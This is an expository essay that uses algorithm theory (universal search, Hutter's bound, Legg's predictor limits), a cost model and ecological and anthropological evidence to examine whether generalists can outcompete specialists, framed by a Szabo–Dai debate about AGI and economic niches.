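A more efficient version gives shorter programs more time, with a program *l* bits long getting a share of 2<sup>−*l*</sup>. The search then takes at most 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as long as running an *l*-bit program that solves the problem and checking its answer. For a program of 40 bits, the length of five characters of text, the factor is about 1.1 trillion. If running the program and checking its answer took one second, the search could take 35,000 years, and each additional bit would double that.

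This factor grows exponentially with the length of the program that universal search has to find, but it doesn't depend on the size of the problem. Szabo conflates the two. For large enough problems, universal search beats any specialist whose running time grows faster than the best program's. Suppose the specialist's time doubles with each extra digit, while an undiscovered 40-bit program always takes about one second. Universal search will overtake the specialist about 40 digits beyond the size at which the specialist takes one second, where both take about 35,000 years.

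Luca Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether a search's slowdown could be polynomial in program length instead of exponential. One reason to doubt this is that such a search would prove that P = NP, which is still an open question. If a problem has an answer of *n* bits, some program only slightly longer than *n* bits contains the answer and prints it almost at once. The search would find that program quickly, and so would quickly solve every problem with short, easily checked answers.

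Programmers can still make the program shorter by choosing better instructions. A program of five instructions from a set of 256 takes 40 bits. If three instructions from a more powerful set of 16 can do the same job, the program takes 12 bits, and the factor falls from a trillion to 4,096. Researchers have made universal search practical by giving short codes to instructions that suit one domain. This supports Szabo's view that knowledge of a domain saves time, although the search procedure stays general.

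Earlier solutions can also shorten the search. The *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* works through a series of tasks, spending half its time on programs that begin with its latest successful program and the other half on fresh programs. Suppose the old solution took 40 bits and the new task needs the same program with 10 bits added. The factor is then about 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, compared with 2<sup>50</sup>, about a quadrillion, for a search from scratch. If the old program is useless, the search takes only twice as long as one from scratch.

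### A factor of five and an enormous constant

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced the huge factor with a factor of 5. His method also applies to problems whose answers are slow to check, if they are formally specified. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the method's main idea as searching through all proofs instead of all programs.

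The algorithm runs three processes at once. One of them uses 10 per cent of the computing time to go through all possible proofs, looking for a proof that some program solves the problem correctly within a stated time. Another 10 per cent goes on calculating what those time limits come to for the input at hand. The remaining 80 per cent goes on running whichever program currently has the lowest limit, in bursts that double in length. The total time for an input *x* satisfies:

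$$T(x) \le 5\,t_p(x) + d_p\,T_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here *p* is any program that provably solves the problem, *t<sub>p</sub>*(*x*) is the proven limit on its running time, and *T<sub>t<sub>p</sub></sub>*(*x*) is the time it takes to calculate that limit. The constants *d<sub>p</sub>* and *c<sub>p</sub>* depend on the program but not on the input.

If calculating the limit is quick, the first term dominates for very large inputs, and the universal method takes at most about five times as long as the best provable specialist. Hutter's example is multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices. If a provably correct method exists that takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> log *n* steps, the universal method is within a factor of 5 of that speed on large enough matrices, even if no human ever discovers the specialised method.

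The difficulty is the constant *c<sub>p</sub>*, which is more than 2 to the power of the length of the proof. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, *c<sub>p</sub>* has more than 300 digits. Computer scientists usually ignore constants when they compare algorithms, and Hutter offers his result partly as a warning against doing so.

Hutter also points out that the search through proofs does not depend on the input. If the algorithm saves its progress, the large constant adds to the running time only on the first use. That exponential time is spent finding a specialist, and afterwards the general method runs almost as fast as the specialist does.

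The theorem's restriction to well-defined problems matters at least as much as the constant. Hutter says the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and most paid work is of that kind. For example, nobody has a formal specification of a good legal brief or a well-run kitchen.

### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

Putnam's construction rules out a computable predictor that can handle every computable sequence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg considered a more modest goal, a predictor that eventually predicts every bit correctly for every sequence that a program of at most *n* bits can generate. He showed that such predictors exist but must be about *n* bits long or longer.

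The proof uses Putnam's idea again. A program can generate a sequence that defeats a predictor by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction, so it only needs to be a few instructions longer than the predictor. If the predictor were much shorter than *n* bits, this program would be shorter than *n* bits too, and its sequence would be one the predictor was supposed to learn.

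The result holds even with unlimited data and computing time. Legg also proved that above a certain level of complexity, around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system, mathematicians working within a fixed system can never prove that a particular predictor has this power. He concluded that developing very general prediction methods must eventually become mainly experimental.

Legg's theorem implies that a powerful generalist must contain a great deal of information. This counts against a short formula for intelligence, but it does not favour specialists. It fits Szabo's description of humans as collections of many techniques.

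Legg also found that only sequences that take extremely long to generate need complex predictors. If some program produces the first *n* bits of a sequence in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, for all large enough *n*, then one short, fixed predictor can learn it. That predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps. After 100 bits, it has to run about 2<sup>101</sup> programs for 2<sup>101</sup> steps each. So a very short program can be very general if it has unlimited time, but a program that has to work quickly needs more built into it.

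### Broad solvers that people use

Practical general methods aim to do well on the problems that come up, without guaranteeing success on every problem. The best example may be the SAT solver, a program that takes a logical formula with many true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. No known solver is fast on every formula. But engineers translate problems from other fields into such formulas, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that they routinely use SAT solvers in computer security, theorem proving and checking programs for type errors. Planning problems in this form can have millions of variables and clauses.

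People in many trades can therefore use the same solver, although each trade needs its own translation. The solver's popularity suggests that it often works well enough that people don't need to write a purpose-built program, but we can't tell from its popularity which would be faster.

In *Adaptive Online Time Allocation to Search Algorithms*, Gagliolo and colleagues tested a system that runs many search algorithms side by side, as Levin's does, but divides the time according to how well each one has been doing. They used genetic algorithms (a type of evolutionary algorithm) with different settings, and the system predicted each one's progress by extending its trend in a straight line. On various tasks the system compared well with a more specialised, state-of-the-art heuristic, and in one case it was nearly 100 times faster.

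This result shows that a general method does not always take longer to run than a specialised one. However, it is a single comparison by the people who designed the system, and a set of genetic algorithms is far narrower than a set of all programs. Specialisation can also bring gains of a similar size. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that careful code and specialised chips can make a program several orders of magnitude faster.

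### When a specialist pays for itself

A simple formula expresses Dai's answer to Szabo, that specialised algorithms are hard to invent. Let *g* be what a generalist costs each time it does a task, and *s* what a specialist costs. Let *D* be the discovery cost, which is everything that someone must spend to find the specialised method before anyone can use it. Over *n* uses, the generalist costs *ng* and the specialist costs *D* + *ns*, so the specialist is cheaper only if:

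$$n(g - s) > D$$

Suppose *g* = 10, *s* = 1 and *D* = 9,000. The specialist saves 9 on each use, so it breaks even after 1,000 uses.

| Number of uses | Total cost of generalist | Total cost of specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 9,100 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 19,000 |

The list of a million names is a more realistic case. Searching the unsorted list takes about 500,000 steps, searching the sorted one takes 20, and sorting takes about 20 million, so sorting saves time overall only after about 40 searches. Someone who needs to find three names will finish sooner by reading through the unsorted list, even though the specialised method is 25,000 times faster once the list is sorted.

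Rare tasks favour the generalist because *n* is small. Suppose there are 100 tasks and each comes up 100 times. With the numbers in the illustration, finding and running 100 specialists takes 910,000 units of computing time, while running one generalist takes 100,000. The generalist also has to be found, but this is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 810,000 units.

Changes in a task have a similar effect, because a specialist that no longer fits has to be replaced. Suppose a task comes up 10,000 times but changes every 500 uses, and each change requires a new specialist. Finding and running twenty specialists then takes 190,000 units of computing time, while the generalist takes 100,000. Without the changes, a single specialist would have taken far less time than the generalist.

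With a new task, nobody knows in advance whether the search for a specialist will succeed, and until it does, only the generalist can do the work. If only one search in four succeeds, the expected saving per use falls to a quarter, and the break-even point rises from 1,000 uses to 4,000.

Szabo's position is strongest for software that already exists. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so *n* includes every use by every customer, and a large market can justify a very high discovery cost *D*. Szabo also stressed that people have already invented a vast number of efficient algorithms. For the tasks those algorithms perform, the discovery is already done, and a newcomer has to compete with *s* alone.

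In the comments on *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Dai asked how likely it was that someone would create an AGI before specialised algorithms had filled all of its potential economic niches. Szabo answered that there was too little evidence to tell the probability apart from an arbitrarily low one. Neither had figures for how much effort it takes to find specialised algorithms, which would decide the matter.

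A generalist that writes specialised programs can also reduce *D*, the effort needed to find a specialist. If *D* falls from 9,000 to 900, a specialist makes up for that effort after 100 uses instead of 1,000. The generalist then loses many of its old tasks to the programs it has written, because they take less computing time to run. Its owner can move it on to other tasks, including writing more programs. Specialists would still win at established tasks in such an economy, as Szabo observed, and the generalist would still be very valuable.

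A generalist also helps when nobody knows how often a task will come up. Its owner can use it the first 1,000 times, which takes 10,000 units of computing time, and search for a specialist only if the task is still there. In the worst case, the task disappears just after the search has taken another 9,000 units. The total is then 19,000, less than twice the 10,000 that the best choice in hindsight would have taken. Someone without a generalist has to spend the 9,000 units before doing the task once, or turn the work away.

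## Specialist and generalist species

Dai asked why specialists had left so many niches for humans to fill. Ecologists more often ask why generalists have not taken every niche from specialists. An insect that can eat twenty kinds of plant has more food than an insect that eats one, and it survives when one of the plants fails. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) traces the question to the ecologist Richard Levins, who wondered in the 1960s why every species was not a flexible generalist, given that every natural environment varies.

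The usual explanation for why generalists don't replace specialists is that adapting to several habitats involves trade-offs. If traits that help in one habitat do harm in another, a species that lives in both will be mediocre in each, and a specialist can beat it in either. Without such trade-offs, Ehrlich and colleagues (2017) note, a "superspecies" could perform best under all conditions and outcompete everything else.

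Szabo's evidence came from economies, where workers can retrain. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* points out that other processes produce specialised organisms. A caterpillar that can digest only one plant cannot switch to another, so ecology is a better test than economics of whether a specialist that cannot retrain outperforms a generalist.

Ecologists call a species a specialist only in comparison with others and in some particular respect. The Colorado potato beetle attacks at least 20 species of plant, while its close relatives each attack one or two, so it counts as a generalist among them. An animal can also be a specialist in its choice of prey and a generalist in the temperatures it tolerates (Forister, Dyer and colleagues, 2012, *Revisiting the evolution of ecological specialization, with emphasis on insect–plant interactions*).

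### Levins's fitness sets

Levins considered how well each possible type of creature would do in two habitats, and called the collection of possible types the fitness set. At the edge of the set, a creature cannot improve in one habitat without getting worse in the other. Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz (2006), in *The Evolution of Resource Specialization through Frequency-Dependent and Frequency-Independent Mechanisms*, describe this edge with a formula. If the best possible score in each habitat is 1, it becomes:

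$$(x_1,\ x_2) = \left((1-v)^{1/z},\ v^{1/z}\right)$$

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the creature's scores in the two habitats. The number *v* ranges from 0 (a complete specialist in habitat 1) to 1 (a complete specialist in habitat 2), with 0.5 for an even generalist. The number *z* sets how severe the trade-off is.

| Trade-off | Specialist's scores | Specialist's total | Generalist's scores | Generalist's total |
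|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (*z* = 2) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Linear (*z* = 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Strong (*z* = 0.5) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 |

The generalist has the higher total when the trade-off is weak and the edge of the set bulges outwards. If the trade-off is strong, the edge curves inwards and both specialists do better. The totals are equal when the generalist is half as good as each specialist in that specialist's own habitat, so a generalist can have the higher total even if a specialist beats it in every habitat.

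These totals assume that the creature uses both habitats equally. If it gets more than about 71 per cent of its living from habitat 1, a specialist in that habitat does better than the even generalist, despite the weak trade-off.

Changes in conditions over time can also favour generalists. Suppose that good and bad years alternate, with one generation a year. A specialist leaves 3 surviving offspring in a good year and 0.2 in a bad one, while a generalist leaves 1.2 in both. The specialist has the higher average, 1.6 against 1.2. But numbers multiply from one generation to the next, so every two years the specialist's line shrinks to 0.6 times its size while the generalist's grows to 1.44 times its size, and the specialist eventually dies out.

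Levins also left out the effect that creatures have on their own food supply. If nearly all of them eat one food, the other goes uneaten and becomes more valuable. Rueffler and colleagues included this effect in a model of a single consumer with two foods. When they let the consumer's searching or its success at catching prey evolve, it became a generalist whether the trade-off was weak or strong, but under a strong trade-off the population then split into two specialists. When they let the time spent handling caught prey evolve instead, Levins's rule held and two different types could not coexist, so even a strong trade-off doesn't guarantee a specialist for every food.

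### How large the cost is

Levins assumed a trade-off and worked out its consequences. In an influential 1988 review, Douglas Futuyma and G. Moreno suggested that genetic trade-offs might not be common enough to explain why so many species are specialised. They also thought that behaviour evolves more readily than bodies do, and that animals often specialise through what they choose to do.

Two decades later, Forister and colleagues found that the evidence supported the suggestion about trade-offs. Biologists had repeatedly raised insect siblings on different plants to see whether families that grew well on one grew badly on another. The correlations were nearly always positive or indistinguishable from zero, because some families were more vigorous on every plant. These results don't rule out trade-offs, since differences in vigour can hide a few genes with opposite effects on different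 plants, but they are hard to reconcile with large, universal trade-offs.

Field experiments give specialists more support. Hereford (2009), in *A Quantitative Survey of Local Adaptation and Fitness Trade-Offs*, collected 74 studies in which biologists moved organisms between natural sites and measured how well they survived and reproduced. Native populations did at least as well as the newcomers in 71 per cent of comparisons, and their fitness advantage averaged 45 per cent of the mean fitness at the site. Populations with a larger advantage at home did only slightly worse than others elsewhere. Most of the studies were of plants, and they compared populations from different places rather than specialists with generalists. They show that adapting to a particular place helps a population there, but not that it does much harm elsewhere.

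Microbes allow a more direct test, because experimenters can watch a generalist evolve. Phage φ6 is a virus that normally infects one kind of bacterium, but single mutations let it infect others. *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion* (Bono, Draghi and Turner, 2020) reports that most of these mutations made the virus grow less well on its usual host. A few made it a generalist with almost no change in growth on that host, or even an improvement. *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations* reports that mutations in bacteria seldom improve growth on one source of carbon while harming it on another. That experiment covered only metabolism and counted changes of less than 5 per cent as no change.

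Some experiments do find a disadvantage to being a generalist. In *Trade-Offs Predicted by Metabolic Network Structure Give Rise to Evolutionary Specialization*, microbes grown on a mixture of galactose and fructose evolved into specialists on one sugar or the other, and no generalist appeared. Legros and Koella, in *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, kept a mosquito parasite for 13 generations on one of four inbred lines of mosquito, on a mixture of all four, or on the four in turn. Averaged over the four lines, parasites kept on all four lines infected 63.5 per cent of mosquitoes, and those kept on a single line infected 58.5 per cent. The difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

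Generalists can also have disadvantages outside the trait being studied. In *Biotic niche expansion constrains the fundamental abiotic niche* (2026), wheat curl mites that alternated between two host plants for hundreds of generations became able to live on several hosts, including some their ancestors had never encountered. However, they tolerated a narrower range of temperatures than mites that had stayed on one host. Testing them only on plants would not have revealed this trade-off.

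Trade-offs can also appear late. In *Single nucleotide mapping of trait space reveals Pareto fronts that constrain adaptation*, Li, Petrov and Sherlock isolated thousands of yeast clones with beneficial mutations. Yeast in such experiments often improves in every measured trait at first, because it starts well inside the edge of the fitness set. Once it reaches the edge, it can improve one trait only by giving up some of another. On this account, many generalists that show no trade-off still have room to improve, and a well-adapted specialist would eventually overtake them.

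Visher and Boots conclude that trade-offs operate in some systems but are far from universal. The premise in Dai's *reductio* that a specialist outperforms a generalist in its niche is therefore weaker than either Szabo or Dai assumed. The premise is often true, especially among organisms that have had a long time to adapt, but some generalists have matched the specialists.

### Why specialists persist without a trade-off

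If some generalists lose no fitness by being generalists, we would expect them to replace the specialists. Remold (2012), in *Understanding specialism when the jack of all trades can be the master of all*, explains why specialists may survive anyway. The explanation relies on epistasis, where the effect of one mutation depends on which others are already present.

Suppose a virus lives in one host, where either of two mutations would help it by the same amount and having both would help no more than having one. Only one of the mutations would also let it thrive in a second host. A population that happens to get the other mutation first becomes a specialist, and nothing in its present host then favours the mutation that would let it thrive in both. It became a specialist because of which mutation it got first, so its existence is not evidence that specialists perform better.

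A generalist may also adapt more slowly. If a mutation gives an insect 2 per cent more offspring on oak and has no effect on beech, an insect that divides its time equally between them gains only 1 per cent. The mutation spreads about half as fast as it would in an oak specialist. A generalist may have a larger population and so produce useful mutations more often, but each takes longer to spread. Slow adaptation matters most when hosts are evolving defences, because the generalist has to keep up with several of them at once.

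Bono and colleagues argue that the real disadvantage of being a generalist is a reduced ability to adapt. When experimenters gave phage φ6 a new host, specialist viruses adapted through at least nine different mutations in several genes, while generalist viruses adapted through only one or two, all in a single gene. Nobody had yet tested the hypothesis directly. Viruses in a laboratory also mutate quickly and live in enormous populations, so the effect may be smaller in animals.

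An insect's nervous system may limit how many kinds of plant it can use. According to Forister and colleagues, specialised plant-eaters choose better places to lay their eggs than generalists do, and decide faster whether to accept a plant. A small brain can attend to only a few cues, so an insect that looks for one plant makes fewer mistakes than one that has to compare twenty. Specialisation should therefore benefit animals with small brains the most.

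### When learning pays

The generalists described so far have one fixed way of life that works passably in several places. A learner can instead find out where it is and behave like the specialist for that place. Suppose, in the example of good and bad years, that a learner always ends up behaving like the right specialist but loses one offspring a year to the time and energy that learning takes. It leaves 2 offspring every year, so its numbers multiply by 4 over two years, compared with 1.44 for the fixed generalist and 0.6 for the specialist.

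This advantage depends on change. If every year is good, the specialist leaves 3 offspring to the learner's 2, and after ten generations its descendants outnumber the learner's by about 58 to 1. When conditions change slowly enough, natural selection can replace one specialist with another without any individual needing to learn. In the simulations in *How learning can change the course of evolution*, populations can follow slow changes by natural selection, but when conditions change faster than evolution can follow, learning adjusts behaviour and natural selection makes the learning more efficient.

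Plasticity, the ability to develop or behave differently in different conditions, can evolve even when the environment changes only between generations. In *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, each simulated individual met just one environment in its life, but every generation met a different one. Plasticity was purely a disadvantage to an individual once its environment was fixed. It still evolved, because lineages without it fitted one environment and failed in the next.

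Experience must also be a good guide to what comes next. Suppose a learner in the example leaves no offspring if it misreads the year. If half the learners misread each year, they average 1 offspring and do worse than the fixed generalist, which leaves 1.2. If only one in ten misreads it, they average 1.8. Experience is also a poor guide when conditions change so fast within a lifetime that a lesson is out of date before the animal can use it. *Origins of Knowledge* describes experiments in which Dunlap and Stephens paired a bad taste with a colour or a smell for dozens of generations of fruit flies. How well the flies learned each association came to depend on how reliable it had been for their ancestors. So natural selection can make an animal better at learning some things than others.

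Learning has drawbacks even when it works. An adult human brain, for instance, makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Growing a large brain and gaining experience also take years, and young animals may die before they breed. If one in ten dies each year, a species that delays breeding by five years loses another 41 per cent of its young before they can reproduce. The survivors must then leave about 1.7 times as many offspring to make up for it. *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles* sets out the hypothesis that good learners can also compensate for harmful genes, which therefore accumulate over generations and may eventually damage learning itself.

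Learning may also be hard to evolve in the first place. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* simulated foragers that gave up feeding time in order to learn. Learning persisted under a broad range of conditions, because better choices made up for the lost feeding time. But the modellers first had to impose a fixed learning period for 10,000 generations. Without it, the learning period could shrink to zero, since an animal whose brain cannot yet use experience gains nothing from collecting it.

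This partly answers Armstrong's objection that most animal intelligence is specialised. Broad learning can be very valuable yet rare, because it needs the right kind of environmental change, reliable experience and enough energy to support the brain, and the first steps towards it may bring no benefit.

### Would a specialist hold every niche?

Dai's *reductio* also needs the premise that whoever performs better at a niche's tasks takes the niche. This is often false when a competitor can live in several niches. *Host diversity slows bacteriophage adaptation* (2021) found that adding potential hosts to a community can select for low-fitness generalist viruses over high-fitness specialists. In mixtures of phage φ6's old and new hosts, newly evolved generalists tended to drive out the specialists they came from. When the new host was scarce, the generalists spread more slowly, and the specialists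 had time to adapt further to the old host and survive.

The premise that every niche already had its specialist is even weaker. In the model in *Variation in the degree of specialization can maintain local diversity* (2012), each kind of patch ends up with its own specialist only if the species produce very large numbers of offspring. If they produce very few, generalists take over and the specialists go extinct, while at intermediate numbers both survive. Specialists can also disappear from niches they once held. Forister and colleagues cite evidence from fossils and living species that specialists are more vulnerable to extinction than generalists, although insects have often evolved from specialists into generalists as well as from generalists into specialists.

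Specialists are therefore most likely to occupy a niche where the trade-off is strong and conditions have long been steady. Where conditions vary or the niche is new, even a mediocre generalist may face no competition. Visher and Boots report experiments in which a host without a specialist parasite selected for generalists, but they expect this advantage to be temporary because such a host will probably acquire a specialist. A specialist virus may evolve within days, but a specialist that needs a new organ or instinct could take millions of years to evolve, leaving the niche open to a generalist until then.

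## Why the niches that humans occupy were free

Humans have moved into a very large number of niches, which were not all free in the same sense. No other species ran oil refineries before humans did, but polar bears were already catching seals at breathing holes in the ice when the first people reached the Arctic and began to do the same. Most explanations of human success fit one of these cases much better than the other.

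### Specialists that evolution had not reached

Dai's explanation was that specialised methods are hard to find, for evolution as well as for people. Natural selection is in a worse position than the break-even formula for specialists suggests. An engineer can spend heavily on a search and earn the money back later, but half an instinct that gives an animal no advantage now will usually disappear before the other half evolves.

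Suppose a method has ten parts, each part could take ten forms, and only one form of each is right. If every correct part helps a little by itself, trying the parts one at a time takes at most 100 trials. If nothing helps until all ten are right, there are 10 billion combinations to try. Archery is closer to the second case, because an animal born with an instinct for making bows but not arrows would gain nothing from it.

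In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) apply an argument that the biologist Ronald Fisher made about genes to the design of bows. About half of all very small random changes to an imperfect bow will improve it. A large random change helps only if it happens to move the bow towards the distant best design, which is unlikely. Trial and error therefore works well for adjusting a fairly good bow but badly for designing one from scratch.

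Evolution can still produce very intricate specialists, given enough time. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by the same three researchers, observes that until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with no cultural learning and little intelligence. Human tools appeared much faster, though. This suggests that many of the missing specialists would have evolved eventually, but people occupied their niches first.

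This explanation is too easy to apply after the fact, because anyone can call an empty niche hard to reach and nobody can list the paths that evolution might have taken to it. A niche that stayed empty for millions of years, although a nearby species could have entered it by small, useful steps, would count against the explanation. So would evidence that general learners are even harder to evolve than the specialists they replace, since a general learner also has to evolve by small steps. The explanation also explains little about the seal hunt, where a specialist was already present.

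### Reasoning faster than prey can evolve

The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 that humans live in a "cognitive niche". The psychologist Steven Pinker's *The cognitive niche* (2010) starts from the fact that nearly every food except fruit is part of some other organism, which has evolved ways to avoid being eaten. Animals run, hide or grow armour, and plants make poisons. Over many generations, their enemies evolve better weapons, or livers that are better at breaking down poisons, and the defences improve in turn.

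Humans can find a way past these defences within a lifetime. A hunter can think of a trap, try it and correct it in a single season, but the prey can respond only by evolving, as the animals that escape survive and breed. If a population of deer needs 100 generations of three years each to evolve a defence against one kind of trap, people have 300 years to invent the next kind. The niche is therefore the opportunity, present in any environment, for an animal that can work out what causes what, rather than a particular climate or food.

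Pinker's best illustration is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in long burrows several feet underground. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its entrance. They light a crust from old termite nests, which burns slowly and gives off thick smoke, and fan the smoke inside. They find the other entrances by the smoke rising from them, and seal them. Then they listen to the ground and dig where they hear the animal move.

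On one occasion the hunters had dug several holes in search of an armadillo and found nothing. One man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow as far as it would go and twirled it, while the others listened for the knot. He then pulled the vine out and laid it along the ground to mark the distance, and they found the armadillo at the next attempt. A burrow is a good defence against animals that can only dig or wait, but armadillos cannot evolve defences against new hunting techniques as quickly as humans can invent them.

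This explanation covers niches that specialists already held. It also fits the belief, which Pinker cites, that prehistoric people caused the extinction of many large animals whenever they entered a new ecosystem. But the extinctions don't show whether the hunters had reasoned out their weapons or copied them from their parents. Men in hunter-gatherer societies don't produce as many calories as they eat until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32, well after they reach full size. Hunting evidently takes a great deal of knowledge, but these data don't show where the knowledge comes from either.

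If every environment offers this niche, we also need to know why other animals had not entered it. Pinker suggests that human ancestors had an unusual combination of traits that made the benefits of further intelligence outweigh its drawbacks. They walked upright and had grasping hands, so they could make the tools they thought of. They ate meat, and catching animals takes more intelligence than gathering leaves. They also lived in groups, where they could learn from one another. Across species, more intelligent animals tend to eat meat, live in larger groups and have longer childhoods. Pinker admits that the historical question may be impossible to answer precisely, because there is only one species like ours.

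Pinker proposes a genetic test of his theory. If the theory is right, many genes that affect intelligence, language or social behaviour should show signs of natural selection in the human line. Evidence that one large mutation produced these abilities, or that selection changed only the overall size of the brain, would count against it. However, the test is poor at distinguishing his theory from those of his main opponents, who also expect selection for brains that can acquire and store knowledge.

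### Skills that nobody could invent alone

Those opponents are Boyd, Richerson and Henrich. They accept that people are cleverer than other animals but deny that anyone is clever enough to work out how to live in even one human habitat. In their view, populations accumulate the necessary skills over generations, and individuals mostly copy them.

The main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur has the right thickness, and wore five layers on their feet. They built snow houses that could reach 10 to 20 °C inside, and heated them with stone lamps that burned seal fat. To catch a seal, a hunter covered most of its breathing hole, fixed a bit of down over the gap, and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The Inuit had no springy wood for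 long bows, so they made short ones from driftwood, horn or antler and lashed a web of sinew to the back to keep them from breaking.

European explorers have repeatedly, if unintentionally, tested whether intelligence can replace this knowledge. Sir John Franklin's expedition left Britain in 1845 with a large library and three years' food, and ice trapped its two ships near King William Island. Boyd recounts in *Culture* that all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. The Inuit name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he sought out the local people and learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

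Franklin's failure is weaker evidence than it looks. Inuit groups were small, and even expert hunters might have struggled to feed 129 people in one place. Amundsen had a far smaller crew to feed. Lead from tinned food may also have harmed Franklin's men, and two years is a short time to invent a way of life.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because they had lived in the Arctic all their lives. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and leisters (three-pronged fishing spears), and custom required the survivors to bury the tools with their owners. For about 40 years the group could not hunt caribou or catch fish efficiently, although the streams were full of char. They had normal human intelligence, a strong motive and a rough memory of the tools, but they could not reinvent them. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin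 Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

### How copying can add up to something new

Boyd and colleagues point out that copying does not help a species adapt if all it does is save individuals the trouble of working things out. Suppose that someone gains 10 points from knowing the right local technique but loses 4 by working it out, so someone who learns alone ends up with 6. When nearly everyone learns alone, a copier gets the 10 points without losing the 4, and copying spreads. But soon copiers are copying other copiers, and the technique they pass on may date from before the climate changed. Copying stops spreading once a copied technique has only a 60 per cent chance of being right, because copiers then average 6 points too, which leaves the population no better off than it was before anyone copied.

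Copying therefore has to do more than save effort. People can learn for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't, which makes both methods more reliable. They can also start from the best bow of the previous generation and improve it slightly, whereas an animal that learns alone can't pass on its improvements. And they can copy whoever is most successful without knowing the reason for the success. A hunter might copy the shape of one expert's bow and the way another plaits the sinew, and so make a better bow than either expert's without anyone having a new idea.

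The kayak keel of West Greenland shows how the process can mix experiment, copying and accident. When guns arrived, hunters found that their kayaks veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed. He then attached a half-submerged wooden plate, modelled on a European ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters copied him but were ashamed of their crude rudders, so they hid them below the waterline, where the plates kept the kayaks steady enough for shooting. Over the next 50 years other hunters refined the plates into the modern keel.

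People can also benefit from techniques they don't understand. Women in Fiji avoid certain fish during pregnancy and breastfeeding, which reduces their risk of poisoning at a dangerous time. They agree about which fish to avoid but give quite different reasons. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy every action of an adult opening the box, including the visibly useless ones, while chimpanzees mostly skip those and so open the box more efficiently. Faithful copying preserves methods whose purpose people don't understand, but it also preserves harmful customs.

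The cultural explanation would be hard to defend if small isolated groups regularly reinvented complex tools after losing them, or if most users of a traditional technique could explain why each step was necessary.

### Apes and young children on the same tests

If people owe their success to learning from others, they should differ from apes in social skills before they differ much in other ways. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old and the orangutans six. Each child and ape took 16 kinds of test, which lasted three to five hours in total. The physical tests covered space, quantities and causes, and the social tests covered learning from a demonstration,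 communication, and understanding what others see and intend.

The table gives the percentage of correct responses, including some of the most revealing single tests.

| Test | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tests | 74 | 36 | 33 |
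| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to a cup with a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills later help children develop the rest of human thought. They found no support for the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence, which would have put the children ahead by a similar amount on both kinds of test.

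These averages, however, combine very different results from individual tests. About two-thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees comes from learning by demonstration, which each participant tried only three times. Without that test, the children's lead falls from 38 percentage points to roughly 20. The two species are also less evenly matched on the physical tests than the averages suggest. Children did much better than chimpanzees on three of the four tests about causes, and the species score equally overall on causes only because of the test with the stick, which each participant tried once.

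Pinker's theory could still be right given that pattern, because it depends on causal reasoning. Herrmann and colleagues mention the possibility that humans are distinctive in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. But they think this ability may have evolved for understanding people and later spread to the physical world. The experiment is also weak evidence about adults. A child who matches chimpanzees on physical problems at two and a half could be far ahead of them by twenty, because of culture, slower brain growth, or both.

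### What Pinker and the cultural school share

Pinker and Boyd's group disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither thinks local genetic changes explain much of humans' spread across the world, and both say that clothing and tools allowed the Inuit to live in the Arctic. Pinker gives language and cooperation as much weight as reasoning. He notes that know-how is an unusual kind of property, since a man who teaches his neighbour to fish can still fish himself, and he says the armadillo hunters had inherited some of their methods. Boyd and colleagues grant that flexible thinking matters and that cultural knowledge would have favoured larger brains. In *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020), Richerson and Boyd describe the ape ancestor of humans as already highly intelligent and moderately dependent on culture for its tools.

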